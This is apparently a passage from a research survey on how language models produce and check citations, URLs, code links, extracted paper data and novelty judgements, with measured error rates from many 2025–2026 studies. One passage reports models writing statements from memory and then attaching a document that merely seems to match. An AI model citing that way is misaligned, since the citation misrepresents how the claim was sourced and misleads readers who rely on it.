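Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, ran a larger test with clearer requests. They gave the title and first author of each of 931 papers to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, and asked for the reference in BibTeX, a format that stores the author, year, page numbers and other details in separate labelled fields. The papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were among the most cited in their field, some were rarely cited, and some were from 2025 or 2026, mostly too new for the models to have learned about in training.

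The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the nine fields.

| Field | Highly cited papers | Rarely cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
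| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Page numbers | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| All nine fields together | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because the request already contained the first author's name. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to match, accuracy over all the papers fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, partly because models cut author lists short and partly because names were written differently. The request also contained the title, and most title errors were small differences in wording or formatting.

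Most of the other errors were omissions, and a blank page number does little harm in a note on a paper. The models left 10.1% of the fields blank, got 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from another paper or the wrong version, so 16.4% of all fields were not fully correct. Of the fields the models filled in, only about 7% were not fully correct, including about 3% that were invented or came from the wrong source.

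When given a full title, the models rarely chose the wrong paper. Of the 1,372 references with any error, only 14 had three or more fields from another source. Wrong journals and conferences were often close to the right answer, such as *Physical Review A* for *Physical Review Letters*, or a preprint server for a paper that had appeared at a conference. Some of the preprint cases may not be errors. Any genuine version of a paper was meant to count as correct, but the study's database listed preprints for only five of 247 AI papers, although AI researchers routinely post them.

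### Details filled in from memory

The models searched for 97.4% of the papers, so failing to search doesn't explain the gap between highly cited and recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models often find the right paper and then write the details from memory, which works for highly cited papers but not for recent ones.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a field from a page or recalled it. New papers may also be harder to find. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data ended in 2024, before any of these papers appeared, so memory can't explain the drop. Search engines had probably indexed fewer of the 2026 papers.

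The search tool seems to affect accuracy a good deal. On recent papers, Gemini got 83.4% of the fields right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude. Gemini typically consulted eight sources per reference, while GPT-5 consulted 50, so Gemini's higher accuracy didn't come from reading more.

Models write more accurate references when they take the details from a database. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib that fetches a paper's record through a service run by the makers of the reference manager Zotero. When GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while they searched, the share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong. The tool helped more when all three models finished their references first and then revised them against the database record. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, the share of fully correct references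 rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the correct fields became wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch credit the better result to keeping the search separate from the revision. That may be part of the reason, but the two methods also started with different information. According to the published procedure, the software in the second method looked up each record with the web address or DOI from the study's own list of papers, whereas in the first method the model had to find the address or DOI itself. A person who knows only the title and first author would also have to find it. The eight-point gain is therefore better read as the benefit of using a database once someone has identified the right paper.

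The database also has gaps. When the models called the tool themselves, 11.1% of lookups found no record, and the rate was 14.7% for recent papers. Anyone who keeps notes on papers should probably store the DOI, check once that it belongs to the right paper, and let software fill in the rest.

### Dead addresses and invented ones

Models also cite web pages, which often have no bibliographic record. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the cited URLs work. They gave the same 100 research questions to eight models with ordinary web search and two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report from the results.

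Their software requested each address and recorded whether the server returned a page or an error. It did not count as a failure the error that websites use to block automated visitors, since the page usually exists. For each address that failed, it looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of web pages. A copy from any date shows that the page once existed and has since gone offline. If there was no copy, the researchers classified the address as hallucinated.

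| System | Addresses | Failed | Failed, no saved copy | Failed, saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

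By this test, the ten systems hallucinated between 3.0% and 13.3% of their web addresses. Hallucinated addresses and addresses of pages that have gone offline need different remedies. About two thirds of the failed addresses from OpenAI's agent belonged to pages that had gone offline, which suggests that the agent had found them in an outdated search index. None of GPT-4.1's failed addresses had a saved copy, so the model may have written some of them without getting them from a search.

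Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents hallucinate 10.7% of web addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But they tested only two agents. Gemini's supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's did better than most of the ordinary models, so the difference reflects Gemini's agent more than agents in general. All ten systems are also old by now.

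In a second experiment, three newer models answered 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields, and 8.2% of their 168,021 addresses failed. The failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 17.4% in medicine and 4.0% in mathematics.

The test can be wrong in both directions. The Wayback Machine doesn't save every page, so a real but obscure page that has gone offline can count as hallucinated. An invented address can also happen to lead to a real page. Topaz and colleagues found a reference that combined the title of a study on fat tissue with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. It would pass the test because the identifier works.

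Rao and colleagues also gave the three newer models a tool called urlhealth, which runs a similar test, so they could replace bad addresses before finishing an answer. On 435 of the questions, the share of failed addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate breakdown for GPT-5.1 gives a higher figure, 2.4% dead or probably invented, perhaps because it includes addresses that the model later dropped. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds.

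The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses. When the researchers opened 600 such addresses from the earlier experiment in a real browser, 89% led to a working page or to a site that was blocking access. Academic publishers block automated visitors especially often, so checks of references to papers are likely to return many "unknown" results, which aren't necessarily errors.

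### Links to code

Claim 3, that the paper's code is at a given address on GitHub, is harder to check than claim 1 because there is often no central record of code links. For example, the journal SoftwareX requires a public repository (an online folder of code and its history) for every article, but according to *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026), the link isn't in the article's record at Crossref, the main registry of DOIs.

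A link to code can be wrong in several ways:

- **Invented:** no repository ever existed at the address.
- **Dead:** the authors deleted the repository or made it private.
- **Moved:** the authors renamed it or transferred it to another account. GitHub normally redirects visitors, but the redirect stops working if somebody creates a new repository at the old address.
- **Someone else's:** the address works but leads to another project, such as a tool the authors used or another group's attempt to reproduce the method.

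Researchers have rarely measured how often models make these errors, and apparently never for the case in claim 3, where a model with search looks for a particular paper's code. The closest figures for invented links come from models working from memory on other tasks. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent popular GitHub repositories, which produces an address that doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that coding models invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they wrote for software packages.

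A model does far better when it can read the paper. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 look for code links in medical papers. Human readers had found 39 references to code in a sample of 500 papers, and the model found 36 of them. A second check traced nearly all the disagreements to problems with the human labels.

A model can copy a link exactly and still give a useless address, because some of the links in the papers don't work. The researchers' software could not download a repository from 38 of the 447 links in the full set of papers, usually because the repository was private, the address was malformed or the link led to a user's profile.

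The failure rate was higher in AI research. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) used a small language model to pick out the most likely code address in papers from five conferences between 2021 and 2025, then tried to download each repository. By the totals in their tables, 10,995 of 42,181 addresses (26%) failed. Of the repositories that downloaded, 19% had neither training nor test code, and some held only a short description. Age doesn't seem to be the main problem, since 29% of the addresses from ICML 2025 failed, compared with 34% from ICML 2021.

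The model, rather than the authors, caused some of these failures. At NeurIPS 2025, 2,067 of 5,066 addresses failed. The model picked a code address in 96% of that year's papers, up from 73% in 2023, so it was probably choosing many links unrelated to the authors' code. Hicsonmez and colleagues confirm that it sometimes chose tools the paper only mentioned, though they attribute most failures to unreachable addresses. The failure rate excluding NeurIPS was still 24%.

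Copying can also go wrong because software that converts a PDF to plain text often breaks an address with a space, a hyphen or a new line. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) includes a warning about this in its instructions to the model, along with an instruction not to count promises such as "code will be released". *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which extracts links with ordinary pattern matching instead of having a model copy them. This prevents invented addresses but doesn't identify which link is to the authors' own code.

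### Checking claim 3

A checker can test a code link in three steps, starting with the one that is easiest to automate.

1. **Does the address resolve?** Open it, follow any redirect and make sure that the repository contains code. If it fails, an archived copy shows that the link is dead and not invented.
2. **Does the repository name the paper?** Look for the title or DOI in the README, the introductory file that most repositories have.
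3. **Does the paper name the repository?** Search the paper for the address, and read the sentence around it to see whether the authors say that the code is theirs.

If the answer to all three is yes, claim 3 is almost certainly right. A no at the second step proves little, because many authors never link to their paper from the repository. Sounack and colleagues report such a link in 36.8% of repositories. That figure is probably too high, since only half of the links their model reported in a small test sample were really there.

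If the repository names the paper but the paper doesn't name the repository, the code may be somebody else's version of the method, or the authors' own code uploaded after publication. Comparing the paper's authors with the repository's contributors can help distinguish the two. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026) confirmed an author on the repository for at least ten of 15 papers with a working code link.

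If only the paper names the repository, a checker has to use the sentence around the link to tell whose code it is. "Our code is available at" means the code belongs to the paper, while "we used the search tool at" means it belongs to another project. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) collected links from the code sections of articles that *Nature* published in 2024, but the researchers still had to go through the repositories by hand to find those written by the articles' authors. A checker also needs the full paper for this step. *Can We Find the Code?* (Chen, 2025) found that, in one small engineering field, Google Scholar reliably retrieved GitHub links from Elsevier papers only when the links were in the abstract.

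### A source that exists and a source that supports the claim

With search, a machine can easily check whether a source exists. The urlhealth software is only 83 lines long and can test thousands of addresses without a language model. But it can't show whether a source supports the statement that cites it. Using it could even hide a problem, because a model that has to replace a dead link may pick any working page on the same topic. Rao and colleagues did not check whether the replacements supported the answers.

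The figures they cite from other researchers suggest that citations more often fail to support a claim than point to a source that doesn't exist. In a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. In 2025, Du and colleagues found better results for later systems. On the same 100 research questions that Rao and colleagues used, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% from a Claude model with search.

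A supporting source is also weaker evidence if the model looked for it after writing the statement. Wallat and colleagues found that, for up to 57% of citations in one set of tests, the model wrote a statement from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. A note written this way can be entirely correct, but the model may have overlooked a source that contradicts it.

Another model can do some of the reading if it can get the text. Peiran Li and colleagues built a system that detected misused citations almost perfectly when the cited paper was freely available, but its accuracy fell to 66–80% when the paper was behind a paywall.

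For claim 1, the catalogue search takes seconds, but someone still has to read both papers to check whether the authors used the records that Okafor and Lind released.

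## Reading numbers and categories out of a supplied paper

Claims 2 and 4 of the example, the accuracy figure and the label "retrieval method", need no search because the model already has the paper. Researchers call this kind of work extraction. For some fields, extraction is just copying, but a model that almost never gets a paper's publication year wrong can still miss three quarters of the paper's limitations.

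### From the PDF to the field

To produce claim 2, a system has to turn the PDF into text, find the passage with the result, read the value, attach it to the right model and test set, and fit it to the field in the annotation template.

Some information is lost before the text reaches the model. A PDF records where each character sits on the page, so conversion software has to work out which characters form a sentence or a table cell. Sharma (2026) measured this loss in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*. Qwen3 4B, a very small model, searched papers on two-dimensional materials for the settings of computer simulations, and an expert labelled some of the same papers from the published PDFs. Conversion had destroyed 6.7% of the settings the expert found. Anyone comparing only the PDFs with the model's output would have counted these as the model's errors.

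Text-only systems also miss anything that appears only in a graph. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,383 experiments from 1,124 sources on cold spraying, which builds up metal by firing powder at a surface. The model used, OpenAI's o4-mini, read only the text, so it missed experiments whose results were plotted but never written out.

A keyword search can miss some of the text the model needs. When Sharma tested one on sentences already known to contain the answers, it recovered 58.2% of the context needed, and 71.1% when it returned longer passages. One reason is that a value such as "40 Ry" (an energy) can belong to either of two settings, depending on the simulation software, which may be named elsewhere in the paper. Sharma therefore gave the model the whole paper, but for 9 of 69 papers the software running the model cut off the beginning of the text without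 warning to make it fit.

The next step, reading the value, depends heavily on where the value is. In *From Papers to Property Tables*, Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro fill in 37 fields for each experiment in 30 articles on how metals break apart under shock. The model took values from text and tables where it could, calculated others from known formulas, and used figures as a last resort. A number counted as correct if it was within 0.5% of the true value. The researchers also gave the articles to Claude Opus 4.5 and measured how often the two models agreed.

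| Source of the value | Values checked | Gemini correct | Gemini and Claude agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or tables | 9,835 | 94.93% | 89.26% |
| Calculation | 1,918 | 92.04% | 85.54% |
| Figures | 214 | 83.49% | 47.75% |

These scores count a blank as correct when the article has no value, so they don't only measure how well a model reads numbers. A tolerance of 0.5% is also strict for a point on a graph. Still, some errors were large. In one figure with small print, Gemini read the multiplier on an axis as 100,000 instead of 1,000,000, which made every value ten times too small. Errors can also carry over into calculations. Gemini once took a velocity of 48 metres per second from a plotted curve when the article's table gave 54, and the stress it calculated from that velocity was about a tenth too low.

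### Attaching a value to the right condition

A model can read a number correctly and still assign it to the wrong thing. *LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026) tested this on 1,426 measurements from 19 papers about alloys, using closed models from early 2026 such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It scored them by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported items that are right) and is high only when both are high.

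The best F1 was 0.95 when the models only had to list individual measurements, but none scored above 0.74 on measurements when they also had to attach each one to the right material. The models also did well at sorting alone, reaching an overall F1 of 0.92 when given the correct measurements to arrange by material, compared with at most 0.80 for the whole task.

Deciding what counts as one material is part of the difficulty. In one paper, the researchers made two samples with the same chemical composition under different pressures. A system that files results by composition would merge the two and give one material two sets of properties. Another paper described a structure in one alloy and said that the "other two" had it as well. The researchers had made four alloys, so a reader has to work out which three they were treating as the main ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed this.

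Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, found an even steeper drop. The two models they tested did moderately well on single properties, such as the country or the sample size, but almost never produced a complete record of an association, with both variables, the statistical method and the strength of the association. The models swapped predictors and outcomes, assigned numbers to the wrong analysis, and merged separate results when a passage contained many.

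This is the error described earlier for claim 2, where 71.4% is in the table but belongs to another model. It seems much more common than misreading the digits.

### Fitting the value to the field

Finally, the model has to put the value into the template, and sometimes it gets the format wrong. Price and colleagues found that o4-mini occasionally returned a file that software couldn't read, especially for papers with many experiments, or changed a field name from "Laser_Power_Value" to "Laser_PWR_Value". A program can repair a changed name by finding the closest match in the template.

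Differences in vocabulary are harder to fix. Authors call the same titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V, Ti64, Grade 5 titanium or TC4, so a database should treat these as one material. Grade 23 Ti-6Al-4V has stricter purity limits, and Price and colleagues keep it separate, although its name looks like another variant. Deciding which names to merge requires some knowledge of metallurgy.

Recording a number can require the same sort of decision. One article in the study by Rameshbabu and colleagues gave a lower and an upper value for the point at which a metal starts to deform permanently, but the template had room for only one. Gemini chose the lower value and Claude the upper, and the researchers concluded that the article could justify either. Both models had read the table correctly, but the instructions hadn't specified which value to record.

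### Wrong values, unsupported values and omissions

The finished record can contain a wrong value (74.1% where the paper has 71.4%) or an unsupported value (a number of test items that is not in the paper), or it can omit a value that is in the paper.

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, measured all three in 90 papers on intercropping, the practice of growing two or more crops together. They compared each extracted record with one that researchers had compiled by hand, and calculated:

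- **similarity (S):** how closely the values match in fields that both records fill
- **factual rate (F):** the share of the model's filled fields that the human record also fills
- **completeness (C):** the share of the human record's filled fields that the model also fills.

The combined score is 2SFC / (SF + C). Suppose the human record fills ten fields, the model fills eight, and both fill seven of the same fields. Then F is 7/8 and C is 7/10. If six of those seven fields have matching values, S is 6/7 and the combined score is 0.72.

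The separate figures are more useful than the total, but they can mislead. Completeness counts the seventh field as covered even though its value is wrong. The factual rate would penalise the model for a true value that the human researchers had left out, because it compares the output with their record, not with the paper.

In tests of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), the best average score was only 0.577, which came from the simplest method, a single prompt containing the whole paper. Splitting the work into stages or among several agents generally gave worse results. In a sample of eight papers, the system of agents produced 15 records for a paper that should have had two, and none for two other papers. Some of the low scores reflect technical failures. Even with the single prompt, one model returned nothing usable for 42 of the 90 papers.

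Lu and colleagues then used the extracted data to repeat a published analysis of whether pairs of crops use land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlap less. With the single prompt, the data from all six models showed an effect in the right direction, but most showed a larger effect than the human data did. Data like these could help someone decide whether a question is worth pursuing, but not estimate how large an effect is.

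### Quotations do not reveal what is missing

A common safeguard is to make the model quote the sentence that supports each value. Sharma used software that rejected any entry whose quotation it couldn't find in the paper. Before filtering, 93.3% of the quotations could be found. In the final data, 473 of the 475 entries had a matching quotation, but that mostly measures how well the filter worked.

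An expert then made 201 judgements about which settings 25 of the papers reported. The system's precision was 95.7%, but its recall was 67.3%, so it missed about a third of the reported settings. Precision here measures only whether the paper reported the setting, not whether the system recorded the right value. The system correctly named eight of ten software packages that the expert had labelled.

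A real quotation can also be attached to a wrong entry. The system stored a measurement of a silicon–sulphur compound under pure silicon, with a correct quotation attached. In 30 cases, the attached quotation was a statement that the authors had not reported the value.

A second filter removed 51 numbers that appeared nowhere in the paper, or 16.4% of the values it could test. Even with the paper supplied, the model had apparently recalled some of these from training. They were well-known constants, including one for a form of carbon that it reported for papers about other materials.

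Neither filter can find an omission, which was a serious problem for an audit meant to measure how often authors leave out settings. When the system recorded a setting as unreported, it was right only 36.5% of the time. Every paper that the expert labelled named its simulation software, but the system recorded the name as missing in about one paper in seven. A blank field should therefore mean only that the system did not find the setting, since the paper may still report it.

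The hardware caused some of these omissions. The same model found 78.8% of the settings on a graphics card with enough memory to hold the whole model. A larger model would probably do better, but the checking method would still miss the same problems.

Price and colleagues looked for omissions more directly. They had a model do the separate, much easier task of estimating from a paper's methods how many experiments it should contain, then compared that estimate with the number of records already extracted. If a paper describes eight experiments and the database has three, records are probably missing.

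### From publication year to limitations

*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of easy and difficult fields. Zabaleta and Lin had 22 open-weight models extract the same six fields from 888 papers about automating literature reviews, and compared the results with human annotations. The table gives the best score for each field, and no single model achieved all of them.

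| Field | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year | Accuracy | 0.97 |
| Research domain | Overlap of labels | 0.70 |
| Stage of the review that the authors automated | Overlap of labels | 0.61 |
| Computational approach | Overlap of labels | 0.37 |
| Evaluation results | Recall | 0.30 |
| Limitations | Recall | 0.25 |

The scores fall as the fields require more interpretation, but the scoring method also changes. A year is scored as either right or wrong. For the next three fields, a paper can have several labels, and the score is the Jaccard index: the number of labels that the model and the human annotation share, divided by the number of different labels that either of them used. If the correct labels are "retrieval" and "fine-tuning" and the model answers "retrieval" and "prompting", the two sets share one label out of three, for a score of 0.33. An average of 0.37 therefore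 doesn't mean that the models got 37% of the papers right.

The scores for evaluation results and limitations measure recall of the human annotators' items. Another language model decided whether two differently worded items meant the same thing, and Zabaleta and Lin corrected its scores using human labels for 100 papers. A recall of 0.30 can't be compared directly with an overlap of 0.37. The drop in overlap from 0.70 to 0.37 is better evidence that interpretation makes extraction harder, since the measure stays the same. The drop also fits the origin of the labels, because the domains came from an existing classification, while the researchers had to develop the categories for review stage and approach themselves.

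It is unclear how well a person would do on these fields. Zabaleta and Lin checked their decisions about which papers to include by repeating some of them weeks later, with almost identical results, but they don't report a measure of agreement between independent annotators on the extracted fields. A second researcher might also score well below 1 on "approach".

No model was both precise and reasonably thorough on evaluation results. Llama 3 70B had the highest precision, 0.92, but found only about 1% of the evidence. Qwen3 32B found the most, 30%, with a precision of 0.45. On limitations, the model with the highest recall had a precision of 0.17.

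Small errors also add up over a whole record. In a separate trial of the full review process, Llama 3.3 70B got every field right for only four of the 33 papers that reached the extraction stage. A model with a 70% chance of getting each of six fields right would do about as badly.

These results are weak evidence about the best closed models. According to the methods section, Zabaleta and Lin ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on the first four fields, but they report no results for these models. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are probably out of date. The order of the fields is more likely to last, because it depends on the questions as well as the models.

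### Free text and multiple choice

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.0 scored lower when it chose from a fixed list of answers than when it wrote free text, even though a fixed list might seem to leave less room for interpretation. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 extract information from 536 papers that simulated the spread of COVID-19. GPT-5.0 averaged 85.0% on free-text fields, 84.0% on single-choice fields and 66.0% on fields where several options could apply.

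Cinar and colleagues warn that the scores for multiple-choice and free-text fields are not directly comparable. They scored multiple-choice fields with the Jaccard index, but free-text fields with a more lenient measure, which divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter answer. If the human answer has two parts and the model gives only one of them, the Jaccard index is 0.5 and the lenient score is 1. Two blank answers also count as a perfect match, which raises the scores of free-text fields that apply to few papers.

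The individual fields are more informative:

| Field | Format | GPT-5.0's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the authors state assumptions and limitations | Multiple choice | 94.8% |
| Link to the code | Free text | 89.7% |
| Country studied | Free text | 85.8% |
| Existing simulation model that the authors used | Free text | 71.8% |
| Types of evaluation performed | Multiple choice | 71.4% |
| Main purpose of the article | Single choice | 70.0% |
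| Authors' main disciplines | Multiple choice | 60.2% |
| Authors' subdisciplines | Multiple choice | 37.4% |

The format of a field explains little, since multiple-choice fields rank both highest and lowest. Most of the free-text fields were for something the authors had written down, such as a country or a web address, which the model could copy. Authors rarely write down their subdisciplines, so someone has to infer them, perhaps from the name of a department, and then choose the closest option on the list. The list limits the possible answers, but it doesn't settle whether a geographer who models epidemics belongs under geography, public health or both.

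In the top row, GPT-5.0 scored 94.8% on whether authors stated their assumptions and limitations, while the best model in Zabaleta and Lin's study found only a quarter of the limitations themselves. The studies used different models and papers, but the tasks also differed. Noticing that a paper has a limitations section is much easier than deciding which of its sentences count as separate limitations.

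People found some of these fields difficult too. Two trained reviewers read each COVID-19 paper and agreed, on average, on 74% of their answers. A third person settled the differences, so the "correct" answers are partly that person's decisions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 agreed on subdisciplines only 49.4% of the time. When careful people disagree and different models do too, the category probably needs a better definition, because even a stronger model can't work out which boundary the list's author had in mind if nobody wrote it down.

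Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a category is clear. When asked whether a paper extended or used an existing simulation model, the two language models agreed with each other 87.1% of the time but with the human answers only 77.6% and 80.0% of the time. Cinar and colleagues suggest that the human data may contain errors, but the models may also have made the same mistakes as each other, since both come from OpenAI and received the same prompt.

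### Claims 2 and 4

Extraction can be difficult even when it takes little judgement. For example, models often misread points on crowded graphs. But when the relevant information is in the text, models do best where they can copy an answer and worst where they have to decide what counts as one. Extraction therefore includes both factual tasks and judgement tasks, and claims 2 and 4 fall into different categories only until someone defines the fields.

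Claim 2 is that accuracy was 71.4% on 1,200 test items. If the 71.4% is in a table, a good model will probably copy it correctly. The greater risk is that the figure belongs to the version without fine-tuning, or that the 1,200 items are the whole test set and the authors calculated accuracy on only part of it. The note should therefore also record the name of the method, the test set and the table, so that a checker can compare the row and column headings.

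The model may also have to choose between numbers. Suppose a paper reports one accuracy for answers that match the reference word for word and a higher one for answers that doctors judged correct. Both are facts about the paper, and which one belongs in a field called "accuracy" depends on the instructions.

Claim 4, that the method is a retrieval method, needs more of this work. The system in the invented paper also uses a fine-tuned model, so a template with one label has to include a rule, such as "choose retrieval if the system searches a collection each time it answers, even if its model is also fine-tuned". Under that rule, claim 4 is correct, and a checker can confirm it from the methods section. A template that allows several labels would require both "retrieval" and "fine-tuning". Claim 4 would then have a Jaccard score of 0.5 because it omits "fine-tuning", although the label it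 gives is correct.

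## Judging whether a paper is new

Claim 5 of the example, that the paper is the first to test its method on clinical text, is a mixed claim. Someone who wants to make or check it has to:

1. define the method and "clinical text"
2. search for earlier papers that might fit the definition
3. compare them with the new paper
4. decide how different the new paper has to be to count as first.

A checker can test much of the first three steps by looking for a stated definition, repeating the search and reading the earlier papers, but the fourth step is a judgement.

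Suppose the search finds a paper by Moreau (2022), also invented, that used a retrieval method to answer questions about X-ray reports. Everyone can agree on what Moreau did. If the definition of clinical text includes X-ray reports, claim 5 is false. If it covers only doctors' notes, Moreau's paper doesn't disprove the claim, but somebody still has to decide whether moving from one kind of medical document to another is enough to justify the word "first". A narrow enough definition can make almost any such claim true. For example, the paper making claim 5 is probably the first to test this method on records from these particular hospitals, but few readers would care about that.

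### How a missed paper becomes a confident error

When a search misses an earlier paper, it returns the same empty result as when no earlier paper exists, so the model may call the paper being annotated "the first" with equal confidence in both cases.

Suppose k earlier papers would each defeat the claim, and the search has an independent chance r of finding each one. The chance that it misses them all is

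(1 − r)^k

If r, the chance that the search finds a given paper, is 0.7, the search misses a lone earlier paper that disproves a claim of novelty 30% of the time. If there are three such papers, it misses all of them 2.7% of the time (0.3³). The model is therefore most likely to be wrong when only one earlier paper disproves the claim, which is also when a human expert is most likely to have overlooked it.

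The share of empty search results that are misleading also depends on how many of the claims are false. Suppose a model checks 100 claims to be first, and half are false because one earlier paper disproves each of them. The search finds nothing against the 50 true claims, but it also misses the earlier paper for 15 of the false ones. So 15 of the 65 claims that pass, or 23%, are wrong. If each false claim had three such earlier papers, about 3% of the claims that pass would be wrong.

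The assumption of independence is optimistic, because papers on the same topic are often hard to find for the same reason. All three groups may have written "electronic health records" when the query was "clinical text", or published in journals that the search engine doesn't cover. In the extreme case, the search finds either all three papers or none, and the chance of missing them all stays at 30%. Suppose instead that r is 0.95 for half of all topics and 0.45 for the other half. The average is still 0.7, but the chance of missing all three papers is (0.05³ + 0.55³)/2, or 8.3%, which is about three times the figure under independence.

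Repeating a check exposes many invented references, but it helps little in judging whether a paper is new, because a search engine that doesn't cover a journal will miss that journal's papers every time. A second search is more useful if it uses different terms or a different database.

### Tying each verdict to an earlier paper

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a system that bases its verdicts on papers it has retrieved, instead of on what a model remembers. It works in four phases:

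1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracts the new paper's main task and up to three contributions that the authors claim. It then writes 6 to 12 search queries, including paraphrases in case earlier authors used other terms.
2. An academic search engine called Wispaper runs the queries. Software removes duplicates and papers published after the new one, then keeps up to 50 papers on the main task and up to 10 for each contribution.
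3. The model arranges the papers on the main task into a tree of related work. It also compares the full text of the new paper with each paper retrieved for a contribution, one at a time, and answers "can refute", "cannot refute" or "unclear".
4. Software assembles the results into a report, without using a language model.

For a "can refute" verdict, the model has to quote the claim from the new paper and the matching passage from the earlier one. Software then checks that both quotations appear in the papers, allowing for small differences. A reader can check the verdict by looking up the two passages, but must still decide whether they describe the same thing.

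"Cannot refute" is much harder to interpret. It can mean that the earlier paper is clearly different, or that it overlaps only partly with the new one. It can also mean that the model answered "can refute" but the software couldn't verify the quotations and automatically changed the verdict. Zhang and colleagues accept some missed refutations because they think a false one does more harm to authors. That is reasonable for peer review, but in a database of notes it would be safer to label these cases "unclear" so that a person looks at them.

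Even when every comparison ends in "cannot refute", the system has shown only that none of the papers it retrieved refutes the claim. Zhang and colleagues say this themselves, and add that later phases can't recover a relevant paper the search missed. In their example, a paper on training AI agents, the searches returned 2,328 results, which the system cut to 73 papers. The search engine had rated 336 of the results for the paper's three contributions as highly relevant, but the system compared only the top ten for each contribution. An earlier paper ranked eleventh for a contribution would not have had its full text compared with that contribution, even though the search had found it.

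The system also ignores figures and can't reliably read equations, so it may miss an earlier paper that contains the same mathematical idea in different notation.

Zhang and colleagues have run OpenNovelty on more than 500 highly rated submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, and published the reports. They say a preliminary analysis suggests it can find closely related papers that authors overlooked. However, they leave the main tests for future work: how many relevant papers the search finds, how often experts agree with a "can refute" verdict, and how well the reports match reviewers' opinions. For the first test, they plan to collect reviews in which a reviewer named a specific earlier paper as a reason to doubt a claim of novelty. This would let them estimate r, the number a user most needs.

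Other researchers have built similar systems. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, modelled theirs on how human reviewers write about novelty and evaluated it on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. *NoveltyScope* (2026) also retrieves and compares earlier papers, but then gives the new paper one of five novelty labels. A label helps with sorting papers, but it hides the fourth step, because the label alone doesn't show how much difference the system required.

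### Scoring what reviewers say about novelty

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested whether earlier papers support what reviewers say about novelty. They compared human peer reviews with those written by five AI systems on 600 papers submitted to three AI conferences.

A small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, first extracts each comment about novelty from a review. Software then searches Semantic Scholar, a large database of papers, and keeps up to 30 candidates. The same model compares the comment with each candidate and gives a score:

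| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +2 | The earlier paper supports the comment |
| +1 | The earlier paper is related, but the comment is too strong |
| 0 | The comment is too vague to verify |
| −1 | The reviewer missed very similar earlier work |
| −2 | The earlier paper contradicts the comment, or nothing supports it |

The score for a comment, s, is an average over the three most relevant earlier papers, weighted by relevance:

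s = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

where v is the score against each paper and w is that paper's relevance. The novelty score for the whole review is (m + 2)/4, where m is the mean of s over all the comments. It runs from 0 to 1.

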